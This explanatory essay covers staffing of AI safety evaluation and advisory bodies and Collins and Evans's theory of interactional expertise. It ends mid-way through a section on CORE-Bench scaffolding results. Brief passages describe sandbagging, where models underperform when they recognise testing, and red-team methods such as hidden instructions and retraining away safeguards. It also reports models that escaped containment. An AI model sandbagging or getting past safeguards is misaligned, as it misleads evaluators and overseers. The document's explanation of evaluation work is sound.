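# What kinds of expertise AI safety advisory and evaluation bodies need

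## What the bodies do and who staffs them now

AI safety bodies are organisations and panels that test advanced AI models or advise on the risks those models pose. Most are young. The United Kingdom set up the first state-backed one, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The companies that develop the models have their own testing teams, and private evaluators work alongside them. The European Union and the United Nations have each appointed a panel of scientists. Nearly all of this work concerns general-purpose models, which a company trains once and people then use for anything from writing letters to planning laboratory work.

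People disagree about who should sit on these bodies. Someone who has trained a large model knows things about it that a virologist doesn't, but may badly misjudge how hard it is to grow a virus, which the virologist knows. Neither has any special training in what a society should tolerate. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do the work of a field from people who can only discuss it fluently. This distinction can help in understanding the dispute, but it is also important to know what the bodies do day to day.

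### Three jobs

Evaluation bodies produce evidence about what AI models can do, by running them on relevant problems or by watching people use them. For example, a government may fear that a model a company is about to release could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. An evaluation body would test whether it could.

Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the result. They have to judge whether the testers got the model's best performance, and whether the laboratory step they chose actually stops amateurs or is one that any patient person can get past. An advisory body is a panel whose main job is to judge evidence like this, most of it produced by others.

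If the help turns out to be real, tests can't settle whether it is small enough to accept, given what the model is good for and who would suffer if things went wrong. That judgment involves values as well as facts, so a person can be excellent at producing evidence and have no special expertise in advising on acceptable risk.

In practice the jobs overlap. The British institute tests models and also briefs ministers. In the EU, companies make the first decision about acceptable risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Each signatory writes down its own criteria for the risks it will accept. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act for general-purpose models, then has to judge whether the company did this properly.

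### How evaluators test a model

Elicitation is the technical work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model given a single question with no other help often does worse than the same model with a search tool, more time to reason and a well-written prompt, so testing it without them understates the danger. Evaluators rewrite prompts, connect tools, build software that helps the model work through long tasks (called scaffolding) and sometimes train it further. They may also ask the developer for a version without the usual refusals, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could have answered. They also have to watch for sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it recognises that it is being tested. Signatories of the EU Code promise elicitation that at least matches what the relevant wrongdoers could manage. All this takes hands-on skill, and a team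 that lacks it will report scores that are too low and make the model look safer than it is.

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to make a system fail or misbehave, so that it can find and fix the weaknesses. With a language model, they might try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards, hide instructions in a document it will read, or retrain it until the safeguards disappear. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attacks proves much less, because a more inventive attacker may succeed later. Results therefore depend heavily on who is on the team, because a computer security specialist and a psychiatrist will try different things.

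Uplift studies measure how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers might recruit people with no laboratory training, randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model, and score everyone on the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores. When success is rare, such studies need many participants. If one novice in ten succeeds without the model, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to two in ten requires about 200 people in each group, by the standard calculation. Someone who has done the laboratory work must choose a task that stands in for the harm without teaching anyone to cause it. Running the trial takes the skills of a medical statistician or an experimental psychologist. Machine-learning skill is needed mainly to prepare the model.

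### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advertisement for a new head. The others work in policy, operations, delivery and national security. Its website mentions senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford among the technical staff.

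In a notice for a post that closed in September 2026, the AI Security Institute described a chemical and biological team in which machine-learning researchers and engineers work with software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. The institute has also invited chemists, computational biologists and people with experience of threat assessment to apply through a general notice, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*. It has some staff for social questions too, including a Human Influence team, and its study of how conversational AI persuades people, which used large-scale experiments, appeared in *Science*.

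Hiring such people through the ordinary civil service would have been slow. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute approached the Commission in 2024 because its candidates expected to start work about a week after applying. British law allows exceptions to open competition where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission therefore piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for defined types of role without seeking permission for each hire. In return, the institute put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, reported regularly and accepted monitoring. The Commission later allowed more exceptions and extended the approach to other organisations. These appointments last for a fixed period, so the institute has to keep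 recruiting, at salaries below what companies pay.

The institute has two equal leaders, a Chief Research Officer for science and a Director for policy, national security and operations. Candidates for Director had to show a strong understanding of AI systems and their security risks or, failing that, an ability to acquire technical expertise quickly. The institute also wanted experience of running complex organisations and advising ministers, but did not require candidates to have trained a model. It evidently believes that a leader can learn enough about the subject to speak for the specialists.

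Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the goodwill of developers.

Its American counterpart is much smaller and has had a turbulent year. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Even if the whole budget went to staff, it would pay for only 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each.

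The centre also has no settled leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has filled in since then. Other staff have also left, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to send three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The plan has raised questions about independence.

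The centre gets some of its evidence from outside firms. In October 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a set of chemistry questions called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions should help government agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. A government that buys or borrows tests this way needs fewer chemists on its payroll, but it still needs someone who can tell a good chemistry test from a bad one.

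### The European Union

The European AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It has few staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the office's AI safety unit, probably the same group a couple of months later. The Commission makes up some of the shortfall with outsiders, through a scientific panel, a much larger forum, and rules about whom companies may use to test their models.

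The AI Act Scientific Panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two years. They alert the AI Office to risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate models. Competition was stiff: the University of Hamburg (2026), one of whose professors won a place, reported more than 1,000 applicants. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), each had to prove expertise in at least one of eight areas:

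- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people, which takes in red teaming, uplift studies, economic analysis and forecasting;
- methods of assessing risk;
- technical safeguards and the company policies that go with them;
- misuse and deployment risks, from chemical and biological weapons to manipulation and discrimination;
- the use of models in cyberattacks;
- the developers' own security, for instance against theft of a model;
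- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception or loss of control;
- measuring the computing power that goes into training.

The call also required candidates to have a relevant doctorate or "equivalent experience", a professional record, and evidence that their work had influenced research on AI or its effects. People without doctorates can therefore be eligible, but the last requirement makes it harder for them to qualify. A skilled penetration tester who breaks into clients' networks for a living and publishes nothing would have trouble meeting it, even though cyberattack is one of the eight areas.

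The areas of expertise lean towards the technical. Four of the eight concern the models, their safeguards, their security or their computing power, and the European Commission describes the people it chose as "leading technical experts". It emphasised technical expertise because the rules on general-purpose models were about to apply. The law behind the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025), includes expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, "as appropriate", in its selection criteria. In the call, rights and discrimination appear only as examples under broader headings.

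At least four-fifths of the panel's members had to be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of those countries and at least one from each if a suitable person applied. The Commission could depart from the country limits to cover the necessary expertise. On the published list, 49 members count towards the four-fifths, one more than the minimum of 48. Every EU country has at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three. The remaining 11 members come from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with two each, and from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine, with one each. A large share of leading AI companies and researchers are American or Chinese, so the rule reduces the expertise available to the panel, although nobody can say by how much without knowing who was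 turned away.

The same list doesn't give members' disciplines, but the better-known names give some idea of the spread. Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of modern machine learning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR come from non-governmental organisations that test models. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu work on biosecurity, Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard are legal scholars, Jakub Growiec is an economist, and Judith Simon, the Hamburg professor, works on the ethics of information technology. Most members work in universities. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, according to ELLIS (2026). Five, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of a single research centre at the University of Cambridge, according to the university. Machine learning and academic AI policy are therefore well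 represented, with a handful of people from other fields.

Although the panel is an advisory body, the Commission may appoint its members individually to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The panel can also ask the AI Office to request information from a company, if a third of the members support it. In the autumn of 2026, members contributed questions to the requests that the office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members need to know how such companies work to write questions that the companies cannot easily avoid answering.

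The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day, has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry (MLex, *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement*, 2026). It deals with the whole Act, including technical standards and the practical problems firms have in applying the rules. Its members include small companies and start-ups, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Panel members may not work for an AI provider, while the forum exists partly to hear from industry. The Commission has in effect assigned scientific advice to the panel and the representation of interests to the forum, which assumes that the two can be separated fairly cleanly.

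The EU's third mechanism covers the people who test models for the companies. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to giving each evaluation team both technical expertise and knowledge of the particular risk. Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications. The first is a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk. The second is having developed a published evaluation method for that risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used. The third is three years' work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is too new for that. A working engineer or laboratory technician could qualify through experience alone, which makes the Code more open than the call for the panel.

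The same appendix covers the team's resources, including suitable access to the model, a computing budget, and engineers to find software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score. It treats 20 working days as a reasonable minimum for most risks. These provisions matter as much as the team's qualifications, because a virologist will learn little in two days with restricted access to the model.

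Appendix 3.5 covers the outside evaluators that signatories must normally use as well. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and proper security arrangements, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. A company may go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception suggests the drafters expected a shortage. The AI Office is now working out how to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, which met with approval and some concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

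### The United Nations and California

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution also calls for balance between the sexes, regions and countries at different levels of technological development. The panel's main product is a yearly report on existing research, and it does no testing. The report has to be useful to governments without telling them what to do, so members judge evidence but do not decide how much risk is acceptable. They include Vipin Kumar, an American specialist in data mining, Martha Palmer, a linguist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa has no obvious counterpart among the staff of the British institute or in the eight areas of the EU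 call. California named a much smaller group of four advisers in September 2026.

### Different people for similar work

Several of these bodies must answer the same questions, such as whether a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In London, virologists and machine-learning engineers work on this full time in one team. In Brussels, a small unit works on it with part-time advice from a panel on which one member may know biology and another may know models, since the Commission asked each for expertise in only one area. Companies that sign the Code need both kinds of knowledge within the team. These arrangements reflect different guesses about whether the knowledge must be held by one person, a group that shares an office, or a committee that meets occasionally.

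The bodies also differ in what they accept as proof of skill. The British institute interviews people and gives weight to experience inside the AI companies. The Commission wanted a doctorate or its equivalent and a scientific record, and it excluded anyone currently working for a provider. A researcher who left a leading laboratory last year with few publications would be a strong candidate for the British institute but a doubtful one for the Commission. The UN's rules put far more weight on where members come from, which makes sense for a report that 193 governments are supposed to trust but would make little sense for a team that has to break into a model quickly.

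Staffing varies partly because the jobs differ and partly because of law, budgets and what each government could do quickly. The Commission offered no evidence in its call that people with doctorates give better advice on AI risk, and the British institute offers no evidence in its adverts that former company researchers make better testers.

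## Contributory and interactional expertise

Comparing how these bodies recruit requires an account of what experts know that other people don't, and of which tasks need that knowledge. Collins and Evans, of Cardiff University, have been developing such an account since the early 2000s.

### Where expertise stops

The distinction between contributory and interactional expertise began with a problem in science studies, the field in which sociologists, historians and philosophers examine how scientists work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) describe the field's history as a series of waves, a description they admit is crude. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly tried to explain why science was so successful. They assumed, as most of the public did, that scientific training entitled people to speak with authority on their own field and often on others. From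 the early 1970s, sociologists looked closely at scientific disputes and found that experiments and theory alone did not settle them. Scientists also had to decide whom to trust, and much of the skill that made an experiment work was tacit knowledge, which they could not fully write down.

These findings weakened the case for listening only to people with formal credentials. If skill comes from practice, some people without degrees must have it too. The standard example became a group of Cumbrian sheep farmers who, after the Chernobyl disaster, understood some things about their hills better than the government's scientists did. Collins and Evans accept all this, but object that it sets no limit on how many people a government should include in a technical decision once it looks beyond certified scientists. They call this the "problem of extension".

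Governments usually have to act before scientists agree, so somebody has to choose the experts before it is clear who is right. Collins and Evans therefore propose treating expertise as something real, which people acquire by spending time among those who already have it, and not just as a title that society gives them.

Sociologists use the term "core-set" for the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute, often no more than a dozen people. Members of a core-set have more experience of the question than their colleagues, but no additional qualifications. Collins and Evans conclude that the boundary of expertise should include uncertified people with relevant experience and exclude most scientists, along with the rest of the public. For example, a distinguished physicist has no more authority on a question in virology than a bus driver has.

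The theory sometimes implies that fewer people should participate. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, before spectators and television cameras, and the flask survived. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask. They had also removed the wheels of the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying 75 dummies to test a fuel meant to prevent fires. Viewers saw flames and concluded that the fuel had failed, but specialists noted that the crash was more violent than planned, that some passengers could have escaped and that much of the fuel never burned. Both times, spectators saw what happened but did not know which details of the set-up mattered.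 Most people who read a chart of an AI model's test scores similarly don't know which details of the tests matter.

### From no expertise to contributory expertise

Collins and Evans drew these categories from their own fieldwork. A sociologist who arrives at a laboratory to study its scientists starts with no expertise and can't follow their conversations well enough to analyse them. After long contact, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which Collins and Evans first defined as enough to interact interestingly with the scientists and carry out a sociological analysis. Contributory expertise is enough to add to the science itself, and sociologists rarely reach it. Practising scientists normally have both, though some are bad at putting what they know into words.

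People can also learn a good deal about a subject without meeting any specialists, by reading popular books or even research papers. But papers can mislead a reader who doesn't know which ones specialists take seriously. Slides that Collins prepared for a talk quote a 1999 speech in which Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, urged members of parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" on the internet about the toxicity of AZT, a drug against HIV. That literature existed, but somebody in regular contact with HIV researchers would have known that most of them gave it little weight.

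Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, gives another example, from the physicists he spent decades studying. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves (faint ripples in space) had not held up, published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about it and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber had lost his credibility, so his colleagues ignored him. The paper looked respectable, though, and the automatic filter of a physics preprint server still let it through in 2015.

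Collins and Evans use "discrimination" to mean the ability to judge experts and their claims without necessarily checking the science. Most adults have a general form of it and know, for example, not to consult an astrologer about a comet. Specialists have a much finer form, which Collins thinks takes years to acquire because it depends on knowing the people in the field.

Referred expertise is experience in one field applied to another. The manager of a large physics project may never have worked in most of the sciences involved but knows from an earlier career what scientific work requires. Collins and Evans expect such a manager to do better than one who has never done scientific work. They are much more skeptical of scientists who make claims about distant subjects, because those scientists usually know the other field only from simplified accounts written after its debates were settled.

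They also argue that two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one learns the other's language, as long as that group takes responsibility for combining it properly. For example, a virologist on an AI evaluation team would not need to learn machine learning if the engineers could follow the virology. If neither side can follow the other, the team needs a translator who is fluent in both fields.

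### Learning the language without the work

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea to a 1990s debate about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that a person could learn a language without having done the things it describes, but he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because they could not join a society.

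From this he drew what he and Evans now call the "separation principle". A community needs both practice and talk to develop its language, and nobody would have invented the vocabulary of tennis without playing the game. But a newcomer can learn that language, including the unspoken assumptions behind it, by talking to players without ever picking up a racket. Collins and Evans hold that such a person, though still unable to play, can understand the game as well as a player does for the purpose of making technical judgments.

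Collins and Evans's "strong interactional hypothesis" holds that in any test that uses language alone, a person with only interactional expertise could in principle do as well as a practitioner. They offer it as a bold conjecture and say they did not really believe it when they set out to find where it failed. It is hard to test because a person who fails may not have had enough contact with practitioners, while one who passes may have gained some practical experience along the way. When the researcher Rodrigo Ribeiro reported that people with more hands-on involvement understood a field better, Collins and Evans replied that people closer to the work also hear more of the talk. They have since conceded that the hypothesis needs changing to allow for the effects of some congenital conditions on early brain development.

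Interactional expertise also goes out of date. Practitioners keep changing what they do, and their language changes with it, so someone whose expertise comes only from talking to them has to keep talking to them. Collins and Evans describe this kind of expertise as parasitic on the practice of others.

An argument Collins had in 2000 gives some idea of the standard they have in mind. Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long, maintained that his team already understood the background noise that would limit the detectors. A 40-metre prototype had got the noise low enough, he argued, and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used a technique called power recycling, which the large detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could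 bring new noise, though he thought removing it would be merely tedious. Collins had found a real gap, but he said "nothing turns on what I think" and did not believe he should have a say in the decision, because Barish had to answer for the result.

### The imitation game

To measure this kind of fluency, Collins and Evans adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from a particular group types questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. If the pretender has learned the group's language thoroughly, the judge should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

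They played the game in both directions, with each group trying to pass as the other. Blind people grow up surrounded by the talk of sighted people, so they should pass as sighted, but sighted people rarely spend much time with blind people and should fail to pass as blind. The same should hold for colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision. It should also hold for perfect pitch, the rare ability to name a musical note on hearing it. People who have it live among people who don't, so they should be the ones who can pass.

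The slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences report the scores. Each is the number of right guesses minus wrong ones, divided by the total number of judgments, including those where the judge couldn't decide. A score of 0 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right.

| Trait | Majority pretends to have the trait | People with the trait pretend not to |
|---|---|---|
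| Colour-blindness | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Perfect pitch | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Blindness | 0.86 | 0.13 |

All three differences were in the predicted direction, but the samples were small. In the blindness test, the 0.86 corresponds to 12 net correct guesses out of 14, and the 0.13 to 7 out of 56. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out another problem, which is that the analysis treated every result as if it came from a different person, although some people took part several times in different roles.

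In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described aloud how they would cross a busy road, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and said whether each was genuine. As expected, blind judges were the best at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind. But sighted judges also spotted blind people who pretended to be sighted, though they were expected to do no better than guessing. They scored 0.67 on a scale where 0 means guessing, which is about 63 per cent correct for a judge who doesn't favour either answer.

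The judges also included 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, with an average of 13 years' experience. They spotted sighted pretenders less well than the blind judges and better than the ordinary sighted judges, but their lead over the ordinary sighted judges was small enough to be due to chance. Arsal and colleagues still conclude that people can acquire this sort of tacit knowledge through immersion. Their game used a single scenario and didn't let judges ask questions, so it is a weaker test of conversation than the original. Even so, the study makes the early results look less clear, and it suggests that years of professional contact may produce only part of the fluency that the theory allows for.

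### Collins as a physicist

Collins attended nearly every meeting of gravitational-wave physicists for a decade from the mid-1990s, and then took the test himself. A physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a specialist in the field both answered. The organisers had ruled out mathematical and personal questions, and they edited the answers to remove stylistic clues. Nine other specialists read the answers, knowing that one of the two people was Collins. Seven couldn't tell which one he was, and two thought he was the physicist.

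By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he ran a harder version of the test to see how much expertise he had lost. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, such as why a future detector should be underground. Collins answered them, and so did three specialists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers read the answers in random order and gave each between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

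| Who answered | Marked by four other specialists | Marked by two ordinary social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave specialists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to themselves and well above physicists who worked down the corridor. Those physicists averaged 2.4 points per answer, where 2 meant "unconvincing".

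Collins also found his mistake about the underground detector, where he had been sure that he was right and the physicists were wrong. He thought the main reason for going underground was to escape the tiny changes in gravity caused by wind moving air around. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, but specialists had since decided that seismic ripples in the ground mattered more. He thinks a short conversation would have corrected him on points like this.

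Losing touch with the physicists was worse for Collins. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, he kept 104 emails from the first two days of their discussion, but he knew only 20 of the 45 senders even roughly. He could read the messages but often didn't know how seriously to take them.

### What passing shows

A person who passes can answer written questions about a field in a way that its members accept. The astrophysicists' scores show that this is difficult, but passing doesn't show that the person could do a calculation, build a detector or find a mistake in somebody's data, or that they would still pass next year. Collins and Evans don't treat the game as a certificate. Most of their results compare groups, and they think few fieldworkers could ever match the contact Collins had. The game is also becoming a weaker guide to how an answer was produced, since ChatGPT's answers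 to six basic questions about gravitational waves agreed with an expert's in the 2026 paper *Large language models eroding science understanding*.

The test's ban on mathematics is a weakness. For *Spot the physicist*, a book review in Physics World, the reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about the suggestion that many physicists manage without mathematics, and was told that it was central to the work. The reviewer also doubted that fluency is what peer review needs. A physicist from another field, with a general training in mathematics, instruments and data, would surely referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

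Collins's rerun offers limited evidence on this. He also asked two physicists from a university that did little gravitational-wave research to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 points and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave everybody between 17 and 19. So general training in physics did not reliably help them recognise a good answer about gravitational waves. Refereeing is a different task, since a referee can check a derivation line by line and the game excluded this. Referred expertise may be more useful for checking calculations than for knowing what matters in a field.

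The ordinary social scientists gave every group about the same score, which led Collins to remark that the public are very easy to fool. Their scores may be the most useful result for anyone appointing a panel, because officials who know nothing about a field can't rely on interviews to find people who do, unless a specialist helps them.

### The technical phase and the political phase

Collins and Evans do not want experts to make the decisions. They divide a decision about technology into a technical phase, where people take part because of what they know, and a political phase, where they take part because they have a stake in the outcome. To show the difference, they imagine London financiers buying the Cumbrian hill farms and keeping the farmers on as managers. The sale would give the financiers the owners' rights but leave all the expertise with the farmers.

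Stakeholders can express their wishes through a survey or a lawyer, but experts have to take part in person, because new problems keep coming up and nobody can exercise a skill on another's behalf. Politics openly and properly belongs in the political phase. Sociologists have shown many times that it also enters the technical phase, but Collins and Evans think scientists should try to keep it out. Courts likewise discourage bias even though judges can be biased.

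How much specialists can settle depends on the subject. Collins and Evans expect some open questions to be settled, such as whether a certain genetically modified potato damages rats' stomachs. They see no prospect of settling others, such as how modified crops affect whole ecosystems, because the system is too complicated. Climate change is harder still because the outcome depends on what people decide to do about it. For questions like that, they include experts in politics, regulation and sociology in the technical phase alongside natural scientists. By the same reasoning, a sociologist could be a technical expert on how a society will adapt to AI, but not on whether a model can break into a computer network.

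### Who frames the question

Critics soon objected to the division between the phases. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Sheila Jasanoff (2003) objected to the idea that expertise is simply a skill that people have. Courts, regulators and governments decide whose knowledge counts as relevant, and they do so differently across countries. Someone also has to classify each question as technical or political, and whoever does so exercises some power. She also thought that Collins and Evans had mistaken the reason for involving the public. Citizens who know no science still need to take part, because somebody has to challenge how officials frame the questions they put to experts.

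Collins and Evans had reinterpreted Brian Wynne's study of the sheep farmers, and Wynne replied in the same journal. He accused them of assuming that people in public disputes agree on the question and disagree only about the answer. In a dispute over genetically modified crops, officials might ask whether the food is safe to eat while their opponents ask who will own the seeds. An AI evaluation body also has to choose which questions to ask. If it spends its budget testing whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen, it has judged that harm more important to measure than, say, the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers.

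Collins and Evans anticipated some of this in 2002, when they wrote that specialists can't decide alone what to do about a disputed technology, partly because the questions put to them may not match the public's concerns. Their reply to the critics rests on the two phases. Citizens have an equal say in choosing the question, which is a political matter, but some people are better able than others to answer a factual question once there is one. *Politics of the Third Wave and Elective Modernism*, which they later wrote with Martin Weinel, looks back on the 2002 paper's hostile reception. The abstract attributes this to confusion over terminology, their failure to discuss the institutions that stand between science and society, and a "political vacuum" central to the 2002 paper. They now recommend answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, in public, before taking "what is always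 a political decision".

This meets the objection in principle, but only if some institution actually gives citizens a say in the questions. It also leaves hard cases. Wynne thought that parents who suspected the MMR vaccine of causing autism were right to demand more research. Collins and Evans replied that research money is scarce and that there was no more evidence against the vaccine than against anything else. Whether a suspicion deserves a study depends partly on the evidence and partly on what people care about, and separating the phases doesn't settle who should decide.

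### How loosely to use the term

A later dispute concerned who may claim interactional expertise. In 2014 Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed returning to the original wording, which required only the ability to interact interestingly with specialists. They thought passing an imitation game was an impossibly high standard, and that a broader definition would help scientists recognise what local communities and other affected people could contribute. The University of Waterloo's CoLab, in *Interactional Expertise*, also values the term because it could legitimise the knowledge of many people whom scientists would otherwise overlook.

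Collins and Evans agreed about the imitation game and said they had never required anyone to pass it. They rejected the rest, and called the resulting looser definition "interactional expertise lite". The 2002 wording, they said, was meant to persuade sociologists to take expertise seriously, and described the expertise needed to study scientists, which is less than that needed to join their technical arguments. They were again worried about the MMR campaign. Parents and journalists spoke about the vaccine with conviction and had an enormous stake in it, so a loose definition might have counted them as experts on its safety. Collins and Evans argued that outsiders who improve a technical decision usually do so through their own contributory expertise, and that interactional expertise matters only in a minority of cases, such as that of the AIDS activists who learned the language of clinical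 trials.

They suggest setting a minimum by asking how much time a person has spent talking with the core specialists, and whether the person can tell without explanation which publications those specialists find credible. They would also ask what sort of questions the person would get wrong in an imitation game, and whether the definition excludes anyone.

These checks are sensible, but they don't specify how much contact is enough. In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen (2014) found substantial inconsistencies in how Collins and Evans use their terms, but still considered the distinction fruitful. Collins and Evans accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees. For AI bodies, a strict standard modelled on Collins's ten years among physicists would exclude nearly everyone, since the field of AI evaluation is hardly that old, while a loose one would admit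 anyone who reads the companies' reports and talks about them with confidence. It seems more useful to ask whether a candidate has regular contact with people who test models, and how recent that contact is. Collins took years to fall behind in gravitational-wave physics, but an adviser on AI could presumably fall behind in months.

### Predictions for AI safety bodies

What follows applies Collins and Evans's definitions to these bodies, which they did not write about. This inference could be wrong even if their theory is right about physicists.

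Testing models probably requires contributory expertise in machine learning, to elicit capabilities, and in laboratory work, to design uplift studies. A person who talks fluently about scaffolding may not be able to improve a model's performance. This prediction would be wrong if teams without practitioners regularly got equally good results.

Advisers who judge tests that others have run may need only interactional expertise. Collins could mark specialists' answers roughly as specialists did, and a good adviser might ask an evaluator the kind of question he asked Barish about power recycling. Such advisers would have to stay in touch with the people who run the tests and know which of them to trust. Useful evidence would show whether these advisers miss flaws that a practitioner would have caught, and whether people with referred expertise from another science catch more.

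Setting the level of acceptable risk should need neither contributory nor interactional expertise. That decision belongs to the political phase, where an engineer who trains models has the same say as anyone else. The people making it still have to understand what the specialists have found and how unsure they are. This prediction would be in doubt if only people with technical training could understand the findings well enough to choose.

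## The case for people who build AI models

Researchers can partly check whether testing needs people who can train or engineer AI models themselves. They can run the same model with more and less skilful preparation and compare the scores. The gap is the amount by which a less skilful tester would underrate the model. This comparison is the best argument for including model builders.

### One model, several scores

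A team at Princeton University wrote CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built on published scientific papers. The model receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. The team also wrote a scaffold, CORE-Agent, to test every model under the same conditions. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in late 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better with a scaffold that used Claude Code, the company's software for programming work. The team tested the model with that scaffold, and the score rose to 78 per cent.

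Carlini had also found mistakes in the marking. The automatic marker rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and others because the instructions could be read in a way the team hadn't foreseen. The team re-marked eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth, which had become impossible because a dataset had gone offline. That brought the score to 95 per cent. So 36 of the 53 extra points came from the scaffold and 17 from repairing the test. The benchmark is small, so each task is worth more than two points, but a gain of 36 points still means about 16 more tasks solved.

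The results for other models, which *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* also gives, are less tidy.

| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

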